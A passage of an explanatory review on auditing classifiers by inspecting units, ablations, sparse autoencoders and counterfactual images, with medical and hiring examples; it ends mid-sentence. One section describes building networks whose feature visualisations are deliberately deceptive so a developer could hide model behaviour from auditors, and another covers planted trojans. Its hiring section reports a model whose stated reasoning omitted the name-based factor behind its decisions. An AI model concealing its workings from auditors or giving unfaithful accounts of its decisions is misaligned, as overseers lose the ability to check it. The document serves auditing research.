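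Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measuring how much accuracy each class lost when a unit was removed. One of their networks recognised 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. A unit's selectivity was a good guide to the loss in the worst-hit class, though again a poor guide to the overall loss.

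So both results can be right, and an auditor who looks only at the average can easily underestimate the effect of ink. At the clinic where staff ink 5 out of 100 benign moles, removing that effect raises specificity from 95% to 100% overall, but from 0% to 100% for the inked moles.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked the 512 units in one layer of a scene classifier by how much each helped the classifier tell ski resorts from other places. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

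| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

This is strong evidence that a few readable units can account for most of a decision. It doesn't show that snow in a photograph affects the decision through the snow unit, because nobody edited the snow out.

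In most newer experiments, selective units matter for the things they respond to. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces specifically harmed a model's recognition of faces. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing a latent for a particular name made the language model GPT-2 less likely to predict that name and had almost no effect on other names. But the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time after five such latents were removed, so they contributed to its answers without being necessary.

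Ablating units in a finished network also can't show what the network had to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training and found that networks could work without it. This finding is important for theories of learning, but less so for an auditor, who has to judge one finished classifier.

### When ablation finds nothing

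Ablation can miss an important unit if another unit does the same job. Suppose the skin classifier has a neuron h4 that is also 2 for ink, and uses whichever of h1 and h4 is larger:

score = 1.5·max(h1, h4) + 1.0·h2 − 2

An inked benign mole scores +1. The score stays at +1 if the auditor ablates h1 or h4 alone, and drops to −2 only if the auditor ablates both.

Patching, which copies a unit's value from one input into the classifier's run on another, gives the opposite impression. Copying h1's value from the inked photograph into the run on the clean one raises the score from −2 to +1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of such duplication that a component may still be important when ablation fails, and that a successful patch doesn't show the component is necessary.

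One remedy is to ablate the direction for a feature, which removes it from every neuron in the layer at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after finding that removing single readable units barely changed a language model's predictions. However, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interventions on directions can create illusions of their own. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) answers that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition.

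In large models, the effect of one neuron may also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 250,880 neurons. Removing one neuron typically had about a quarter of the effect that rounding errors alone could produce. Rankings of single neurons by importance hardly agreed between two halves of the data (0.059, where 1 is perfect agreement). For groups of 100 neurons, agreement rose to 0.781. An image classifier with a few hundred units per layer is easier to study, as the bed neuron shows.

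The replacement value also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Suppose h1 averages 1.4 at some hospital. If the auditor replaces h1 with this average in the original skin classifier, even a clean, smooth mole scores 1.5 × 1.4 − 2 = +0.1, so the classifier flags every photograph. Setting h1 to zero instead clears every photograph that doesn't show uneven colour.

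### A unit for feathers that looks like a unit for donuts

Auditors who can't find enough photographs of a cue may turn to feature visualisation, which changes the pixels of a synthetic image to make a unit fire more. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which the resulting images were unrelated to the unit's normal behaviour.

They started with a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to donuts. They then trained a small detector E to output 1 for real photographs and 0 for synthetic images. This is easy, because a synthetic image looks unnatural at every stage. With k as a large constant, the deceptive unit A works like this:

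A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

E is 1 for a real photograph, so the donut term is cut to zero and A equals F. E is 0 for a synthetic image, so the feather term is cut to zero and A equals D. Synthesising an image to excite A therefore produces a donut, even though A responds only to feathers in real photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a different trick, which needs no detector, to make all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide from a regulator what its model does. The researchers don't know whether this will ever be a realistic threat, but they advise outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisation.

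Ordinary networks are a more practical concern. The researchers synthesised images for the classes of an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared how the network processed them with how it processed photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, a class's synthetic image resembled photographs of that class about as little as it resembled photographs of other classes, and the resemblance rose only in the last third. This gives some support to Cammarata's distrust of the images that made unit 55 look like a cat-and-car neuron. His team's revised method addresses the same problem.

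They also proved that knowing which inputs excite a unit most and least isn't enough, in general, to predict whether its value for a new input will be nearer the top or the bottom of its range. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained units may be more predictable. Still, it is a good reason to use photographs to test any label that a synthetic image suggests.

### Labels that change with the data

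Real examples can mislead too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most activated each of several neurons in BERT, an older language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 appeared to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, it appeared to respond to sentences that began with a date and described an event. In novels, it appeared to respond to characters handling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear and consistent meaning.

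The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of sentences. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for sentences chosen at random.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences farthest in any direction will therefore often be neighbours and resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning. Some directions kept a meaning in all four collections, so the illusion isn't universal. What they call neurons are entries in the layer's output, so the result is weaker evidence against the hidden neurons that Cammarata examined.

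The same problem can arise when a classifier is used at another hospital. Suppose an auditor labels h1 at a hospital where nobody uses ink. Every photograph that activates h1 shows an irregular border, so the label "irregular border" passes every test. A second hospital uses the same network and photographs 100 benign moles, 60 of them inked, and 5 melanomas, none inked and 4 with an irregular border. There, h1 activates on 64 photographs, those of the 60 inked moles and the 4 melanomas with an irregular border, so the label is right for only 4 of the 64, or 6%.

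The auditor should therefore repeat the labelling with photographs from the second hospital before relying on the label there. testingthewaters argues similarly that, if language-model neurons are readable, an explanation of them should predict what the model will do in situations not used to develop it, and should be more informative than reading the prompt. testingthewaters suggests trying the explanation on gibberish, on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and on malicious prompts. For a skin classifier, the equivalents might be blurred photographs, tattoos and an unfamiliar camera. The essay includes no results from such tests, so it is a reason to withhold judgment about the readability claims, not evidence against them.

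How well a sparse autoencoder's latents capture a concept also depends on the data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studied a small chat model whose direction for refusing requests was already known. An autoencoder trained on web text failed to capture that direction with a few latents, but one trained on chat data succeeded. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that latents for whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently to new kinds of question.

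### What a dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ never quite matches the neuron values x. The difference, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. No latent describes it, but the classifier still uses it. In the last layer, its contribution to the score is

Σ_k w_k e_k

where w_k is the weight of neuron k.

A dictionary with a small error can still miss an important cue. Suppose the skin classifier has hundreds of other neurons, and the variances of all the neurons in the layer add up to 100. Ink appears in 5% of photographs and raises h1 and h3 by 2 each, which accounts for (2² + 2²) × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.38 of that 100. A dictionary that captures everything except ink will explain 99.6% of the variance, but it will miss 3 points of the score on every inked mole, enough to change a score of −2 to +1.

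The autoencoders in *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) come close to this level of accuracy. They reconstruct two layers of a model that predicts the course of patients' diseases, explaining more than 99.7% of the variance in each. But replacing the original activations with the reconstruction changed the model's top prediction in 1.4% of cases for one layer and 1.9% for the other. Many of these may have been close calls, since the model chooses among over a thousand possible entries and is often wrong. However, a shortcut is also most likely to change a decision when the call is close.

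Losses have been larger in medical images. Wesp and colleagues measured how well their two trained networks identified anatomy, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The original activations scored 0.907 and 0.912, and the best sets of latents recovered 90.2% and 93.0% of those scores. Reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to how much useful information the autoencoders kept. Those for the general-purpose network reconstructed its activations less accurately than those for the biomedical network, but kept more of this information.

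Researchers often report the share of a model's performance that remains with the dictionary in place, which can make the loss look smaller than it is. If a two-way classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the dictionary preserves 89% of its advantage over guessing but doubles its errors. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* proposed instead measuring the loss by how much computation it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the altered one. By this measure, inserting OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computation. Bushnaq's estimate is from 2024, and he considered the autoencoder's result the best reported at the time.

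*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error into a part that a weighted sum of the activations can predict and a remainder. Both parts carried information that the language model needed for its predictions.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary's entries match the features the classifier uses. Suppose ink moves the activations along (1, 0), and a dictionary contains only (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Adding the two entries gives (1.2, 0), which perfectly reconstructs ink at strength 1.2, although neither entry points in ink's direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, in a simple case like this, infinitely many TopK dictionaries have zero error. A penalty on the sum of the latents would favour a single ink entry here, but in practice the latents a dictionary learns depend a lot on chance. *Sparse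 Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that two large dictionaries for the same layer of a language model shared only about 30% of their latents.

An auditor can list the error's contribution to the score beside those of the latents. If a photograph of an inked mole scores +1 in total and the error contributes +3, the latents can't explain why the classifier flagged it. A group of such photographs would be a good place to look for a cue that the dictionary has missed.

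### Rules for drawing conclusions

Researchers have no agreed rules for inferring how a network works from findings like these. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose some, borrowing from neuroscience, where scientists have faced similar problems with brain cells. They begin with measurement, because every conclusion depends partly on the method behind it. They also ask researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A readable neuron doesn't show that the network organises the decision by neurons, since the same information may be spread across many of them.

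A network may also contain information it doesn't use, so Hu and colleagues want evidence that later parts of the network depend on it. Even if ablating a unit changes the output, that shows only that the unit matters, not what it does. When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate, so the result reflects both the removal and the compensation. A similar problem arises in songbirds, where temporarily silencing one brain region impairs singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region.

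Researchers should establish a unit's role by stating what operation it performs, predicting what should and shouldn't change when they interfere with it, and testing those predictions. Hu and colleagues then ask how the roles fit together, and which parts of the explanation still hold when the network, the data or the training run changes.

Applied to a classifier, these rules allow roughly the following conclusions:

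| Evidence | What an auditor may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar photographs activate the unit | The unit responds to something common in those photographs | Which shared property it is, and whether the classifier uses it |
| A synthetic image shows a cue | The cue is worth testing | Whether the unit responds to it in photographs |
| A probe detects the cue | The layer contains information about the cue | Whether the decision depends on it |
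| Ablating the unit changes the score | The classifier depends on the unit in these cases | What the unit responds to |
| Ablating the unit changes nothing | The classifier can manage without that unit alone | Whether another unit does the same job |
| Editing the cue changes the score | The cue, or something edited along with it, affects the decision | Which units carry the effect |
| Holding the unit fixed removes that change | The effect goes through the unit in these cases | Whether it does so at another hospital |

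The proposal doesn't include a minimum effect size or number of cases to check. It also requires more than some audits need. If a classifier repeatedly changes its answer from "cancer" to "no cancer" when ink is washed off benign moles, a hospital has reason to reject it, whether or not anyone can find the neuron responsible. Finding the neuron is more useful to the developer who has to repair the classifier.

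## What feature-level audits find in medical-image classifiers

The ink in the invented skin classifier is based on a real case. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas without ink, then again with marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the marks out of the photographs.

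| Photographs | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The ink caused 41 more false alarms. The cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than those that never had ink, so something else around the moles, or the moles' size in the frame, was probably raising the scores too.

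The team found this by suspecting ink and testing it directly, and they used heat maps of the influential pixels to confirm that the blue marks were involved. They did not examine individual units. A later study did the same with scale bars, the small rulers in many skin photographs. Physician's Weekly reports that four of the scale bars lowered a classifier's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the classifier flags every benign mole.

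### X-rays that gave away their source

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. To find out what such networks relied on, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

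On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. This suggested that they relied on shortcuts but didn't show which ones. Heat maps highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as it should, but it often added or removed the letters too.

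They then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's score rose by 13.85, enough to move a predicted probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

Testing a classifier at another hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. Researchers have shown that networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both the training and test hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut at both.

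This audit came closer than the ink study to finding an unsuspected fault. The researchers expected the networks to use some difference between the sources, and the heat maps suggested which one. But as in the ink study, they didn't have to interpret individual neurons.

### A search engine for neurons

SemanticLens, a tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, audits a classifier by examining its units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) applies the tool to single neurons, though it also works with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Dreyer also worked on PURE, the method for splitting mixed neurons.

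The tool first collects the images that activate each neuron most and crops them to the part that the neuron responded to. It then uses a network like CLIP to turn each crop into a list of numbers that can be compared with the lists for words. The average of these lists represents the neuron:

θ = (1/n) Σ F(x)

Here F(x) is the list for crop x, and n is the number of crops. Thirty crops were enough in the tests on ordinary photographs. The auditor can type "ruler", and the tool ranks every neuron by how similar its θ is to the list for that word. It subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty text, because some neurons are slightly similar to everything.

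For an audit, someone writes one list of sound concepts and another of spurious ones. Each neuron gets two scores:

sound = highest similarity to a sound concept − similarity to the empty text

spurious = highest similarity to a spurious concept − similarity to the empty text

A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributed to the classifier's decisions. An auditor can then ignore a neuron that responds to rulers if it hardly affects those decisions.

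With invented numbers, four neurons in a skin classifier might look like this:

| The neuron's crops show | Best sound match | Best spurious match | Empty text | Sound score | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragged borders | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Rulers | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.20 | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Ragged borders and ink | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Something on neither list | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

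The third neuron is h1 from the earlier examples. An auditor would see from its two positive scores that it is mixed, but only if ink is on the list and appears in enough of the crops. If the crops show many unrelated things, their average may not resemble any of them, and the neuron will look like the fourth one. Dreyer and colleagues advise auditors to examine neurons like the fourth by hand, since these might represent a cue that nobody thought to list.

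### A melanoma classifier and the ABCDE rule

Dermatologists use the letters ABCDE to remember the warning signs of melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues checked whether a network trained to tell melanomas from other lesions had neurons for these signs. They translated the letters into phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". "Evolving" means the lesion changes over time, which a single photograph can't show, so they used "crusty surface" instead. Their list of spurious features contained hairs, plasters, red skin, rulers, dark image corners and skin markings. They compared the neurons with the phrases using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

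The network had neurons for several medically sound concepts, including blue-white veils and irregular streaks. It also had neuron 403 for scale bars, neuron 508 for blue plasters and neuron 272 for red skin. The plaster and red-skin neurons contributed strongly to the answer "other", so the network might miss a melanoma next to a plaster. The scale-bar neuron contributed slightly more to "melanoma", which fits the false alarms in the scale-bar study.

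The whole list of spurious cues came from earlier studies, so SemanticLens located known kinds of fault in a particular network rather than discovering an unknown cue. It did this without anyone having to photograph lesions with and without plasters, which could save an auditor a lot of work.

The comparison network can also introduce errors. If surgical ink appeared mostly on melanomas in its training photographs, the network may represent ink as similar to the phrase "ragged border". A neuron that responds to ink could then score well for ragged borders, a medically sound concept.

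### Removing the spurious neurons

The team tried to repair the network by removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, chosen by their labels. They also tried retraining the network on altered data. They used the pictures that activated the suspect neurons to find training photographs with rulers, plasters or red skin, and removed those photographs. They then pasted artificial versions of these cues onto random training photographs, so that the cues no longer predicted the diagnosis.

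Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on photographs without the cues, and accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The team then pasted real rulers and plasters onto clean test photographs and gave others a red tint. Retraining made the network much less sensitive to these changes, but removing the neurons helped only a little. Even without the 40 neurons, the network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma fell by more than 20% when the team added the tint.

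The remaining neurons evidently still carried information about the cues, as h4, the second ink neuron, did in the invented classifier. A developer who removed the labelled neurons and checked only ordinary accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

The effect of the tint is also hard to reconcile with the label "red skin". If the network treats red skin as evidence for "other", reddening a harmless lesion should make the right answer more likely, but accuracy fell. The tint may have changed the colour of the lesion as well as the skin around it, or other neurons may respond to red in the opposite way. The label was still useful for choosing what to test.

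### The neurons that matched nothing

The best evidence that inspecting a network's individual units can reveal a fault nobody had listed in advance comes from a classifier of ordinary photographs. Dreyer and colleagues listed concepts they expected the network to use to recognize oxen, such as horns, then examined the important neurons that matched none of them. The pictures for three of these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appeared in the training photographs of oxen.

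The researchers then generated pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, with no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores for these with its scores for real photographs of oxen. A randomly chosen ox photograph scored higher than a randomly chosen generated picture more than 98% of the time, so the network was unlikely to mistake any single cue for an ox. When the generated pictures contained all three cues, the figure fell to 91%, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers, out of 1,000 classes, for more than half of them.

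An auditor who tested the three cues one at a time could easily have dismissed them. Examining the neurons suggested a combination to test, and the test showed that the combination mattered.

The team found at least one spurious or background cue for each of 26 other classes, such as snow for shovels and a child for screwdrivers. These findings are harder to judge because snow may add very little to the shovel score, and a unit's contribution in real photographs doesn't show how often the cue causes a mistake.

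Unmatched neurons are also harder to inspect in some networks than in others. Dreyer and colleagues found several polysemantic neurons in a VGG-16 trained on ordinary photographs, and these tended to match the listed concepts less well. The melanoma classifier is also a VGG-16, so its unmatched neurons may include many polysemantic ones that are hard to interpret even by hand.

### Photographs altered to change the answer

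In the 2023 preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five dermatology classifiers, including two smartphone apps. They found unlisted cues without interpreting any units. Several of them had worked on the COVID-19 study.

For each classifier, the researchers trained generative networks to alter photographs of skin lesions. The networks produced two versions of a photograph, both close to the original, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The researchers designed the training so that the networks would change only what affected the classifier's answer. Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of pairs, without knowing which version the classifier considered malignant, and recorded the differences in their own words.

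In most pairs, one lesion was darker than the other. This was the most common difference, and dermatologists also use it. But the dermatologists also noted differences in the surrounding skin, such as its texture, hairs, brown spots and a pink tint. The preprint describes several of the undesirable cues as previously unreported. Smooth skin around a lesion made one smartphone app, Scanoma, more likely to predict "malignant".

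This method avoids the problem of mixed units. In the invented classifier, the generative network could raise the score either by roughening the mole's border or by drawing ink beside it. A dermatologist would see which it had done, even though both changes act through h1. But if roughening the border were easier, the network might always do that, and the audit would miss the ink. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that how often a cue appears in their pairs depends partly on the generative network, and that the method reveals little about cues that are rare in the photographs.

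The researchers tested the effect of pink tint on its own by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs. Making a photograph pinker moved the output of the classifier DeepDerm towards benign and that of Scanoma towards malignant, as the altered pairs had suggested. The largest change in DeepDerm's output was 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1. Existing techniques couldn't change most of the other cues one at a time, so the evidence for those cues is weaker.

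The classifiers were often more likely to predict "malignant" when the surrounding skin was darker, but the team couldn't tell whether they were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. A classifier that responds to lighting could still treat patients with dark skin unfairly, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

The method can also be used outside dermatology. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar framework for eye photographs and chest X-rays, and also uses it to examine a classifier that predicts a patient's race.

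Altered photographs don't show where in the network a cue acts, so they are less useful than a list of neurons to a developer who wants to remove the cue. This may not be much of a disadvantage, because removing the labelled neurons did little for the melanoma classifier, and retraining depends more on knowing what the cue is than where it acts.

### Planting a fault

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's faults, so nobody can say how many an audit missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting faults themselves.

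One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The team added a hospital's tag to every training X-ray of a child before puberty, so that the tag predicted the answer. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background instead, and the team repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to new pictures moved them into the class paired with that cue in training more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

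They tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, TCAV (which tests whether a labelled concept affects the score), and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an answer. None of these examines single units, but an auditor might use any of them for the same purpose.

When the tag was present, the heat maps highlighted it for sound networks as well as faulty ones. The table gives the similarity between the heat maps for the hand X-rays and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

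| Heat-map method | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

An auditor who saw a bright tag on one of these maps could therefore easily and mistakenly conclude that a sound network relied on it. TCAV was less prone to this error. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it detected the blur less reliably. When they tested only medical concepts, TCAV's results for faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell the networks apart.

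The researchers also compared heat maps for X-rays without the tag, which are all an auditor might have if the cue is unknown. They concluded that the maps gave no warning. The evidence for this is less clear, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the faulty network's maps and the sound network's was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own scale. But an auditor usually has only one network, so could not see this difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and gives a more optimistic view of whether some of them can help with unknown shortcuts.

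A study with people is stronger evidence. The team asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and warned half of them about possible spurious cues. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
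| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. The heat maps and TCAV made people somewhat more doubtful of it, but the median rating was only 3, the middle of the scale. The training pictures made people equally doubtful of the sound model. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model.

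### Looking for planted triggers in neurons

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested the reading of neurons more directly. They planted 12 trojans in a network that classifies ordinary photographs, each of which made it give a particular wrong answer when a trigger was present. A smiley patch made the network label pictures "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a real fork in the picture made it answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Four other triggers changed the style of the whole picture, such as by giving it the texture of elephant skin.

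The researchers then used nine methods to synthesise pictures that might reveal the triggers. Two versions of feature visualisation used neurons inside the network. To choose these neurons, they doubled the value of each neuron in the layer before the output and kept the ten whose doubling most increased the score for the wrong answer. They then generated pictures to activate those ten.

Of the 1,000 participants, 100 saw pictures from each of the nine methods, and another 100 saw pictures from all nine. For every trojan, they chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method averaged more than 50%. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% had recognised it. No method worked for the triggers that changed the style.

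Pictures made to directly activate the output for the wrong answer were more helpful than pictures of the inner neurons. Casper and colleagues think the network recognised triggers through combinations of neurons, and that studying ten neurons produced many irrelevant pictures. Their explanation is consistent with the view that auditors should not rely on single neurons.

The test is weaker evidence against reading neurons in general, because it used only synthetic pictures, which can misrepresent what a neuron responds to in photographs. SemanticLens uses real photographs for that reason. But if none of those photographs contains the trigger, no neuron's top pictures will show it. This is likely when someone has hidden a fault on purpose, and less likely with a shortcut, because the network had to learn the shortcut from its training photographs.

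In other ways, the test was easier than a real audit. Participants knew there was a fault and had the right answer in front of them, and networks tend to learn planted faults strongly. The researchers also tested 16 heat-map tools on pictures that contained a trigger, and most did little or no better at locating it than a program that only outlines edges.

### What a test of latents would need

Planted faults would also be a good way to test sparse autoencoders on medical images. Wesp and colleagues show that latents from their autoencoders for CT and MRI scans can represent scan type, body part and patient demographics. A diagnostic classifier could misuse scan type or demographics, but the study did not include a faulty classifier.

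It did include one small test of searching latents by text, using a request for CT scans of an elderly patient's abdomen. With one of the two image networks, the language model picked latents that mixed CT with MRI, and the search returned chest scans. With the other network, the search returned abdominal scans, but matching the patient's age remained unsolved. An auditor who typed "elderly patient" and found no suitable latent would have little reason to conclude that a classifier ignored age.

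In a fairer test, researchers would train one diagnostic network with a planted hospital tag and another without it. Auditors who didn't know about the tag would examine the latents of both and report every cue they considered suspicious. The researchers could then count how often the auditors found the tag in the faulty network and how many harmless cues they reported in the sound one.

### Which discoveries came from units

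None of the real medical faults described here was first discovered by inspecting an individual unit. SemanticLens found three of them again in one network, and its only clear discoveries beyond its own lists were in the network for ordinary photographs.

| Fault | What first pointed to it | Test that changed the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ink on skin | A suspicion about surgical markings | Photographing the same lesions with and without ink |
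| Letters on chest X-rays | Poor results in Spain, then heat maps | Swapping the letters |
| Rulers, plasters and red skin | Earlier studies, then a search of the neurons | Pasting in the objects or adding a tint |
| People, palm trees and carts for "ox" | Reading important neurons | Generating pictures without an ox |
| Pink tint in skin photographs | Dermatologists' comparison of altered pairs | Shifting the colours |

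The number of false alarms is mostly unknown. Casper and colleagues always planted a fault, so they couldn't measure how often participants would report one in a sound network. In the melanoma audit, the team removed all 40 neurons together, so the result can't show how many of the 40 labels were right. The dermatologists' comparison produced a long list of cues, and the colour test confirmed one of them. Adebayo and colleagues did include sound networks, and the heat maps for those networks often highlighted a tag that the network wasn't using.

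## What feature-level audits find in hiring, health-text and moderation decisions

Removing a person's race or sex from a job application or hospital note is harder for an auditor than washing the ink off a mole and photographing it again. Even if the auditor deletes the words that state it, a name, address or college may still reveal it. Many of the systems that now process such texts are language models, which were not built as classifiers.

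### How a language model becomes a classifier

To use a language model as a hiring classifier, someone gives it a job application with an instruction such as "answer Yes or No" and treats the answer as the label "interview" or "reject".

Before answering, the model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier words. The difference between two logits works as a score:

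score = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

If the logits are 14.8 and 14.0, the score is 0.8. The formula used for the skin classifier turns this into a 69% probability of "Yes", ignoring all other words. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is a weighted sum of the model's final activations, so the score, which is their difference, is also a weighted sum. An auditor can therefore use the same tools as for an image classifier, including probes, ablations and sparse autoencoders.

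A model can respond to a trait the text never mentions. A first name usually suggests a sex and often an ethnic group, and an address can suggest race in a segregated city. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites earlier findings that language models can also infer such traits from writing style. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model's activations put into words, the descriptions included users' gender or occupation where the context hinted at it.

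### Gaps that appear with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks gave language models the same CV twice, changing only the name and pronouns, and compared how often each version got an interview. They used real CVs from people in information technology, and every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias.

With a simple prompt, the warnings seemed to work. The gap between Black and white candidates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and the description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

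The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The written reasoning did not help identify the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her government experience was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

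These models are one or more generations old, so current ones may not have gaps of the same size. The more lasting lesson is that a classifier can pass a fairness test with a short prompt but fail it with the prompt an employer uses.

When an auditor changes a trait such as race or sex, the decision may change only because the model is sensitive to small edits of any kind. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, studied models that summarise CVs or rank applicants. The ranking models could be about as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or sex as to changes in those traits. An auditor should therefore also test neutral edits for comparison. This general sensitivity probably doesn't explain the results of Karvonen and Marks, because random changes would not favour the same groups every time.

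### Shifting everyone to the midpoint

To close the gaps, Karvonen and Marks changed the open models' activations. They started with an earlier study's short invented texts about people whose race and sex were known. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for one racial group from those for the other and adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. They scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction for race, and found a direction for sex in the same way.

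They then shifted each new list of activations v to the midpoint b between the two groups:
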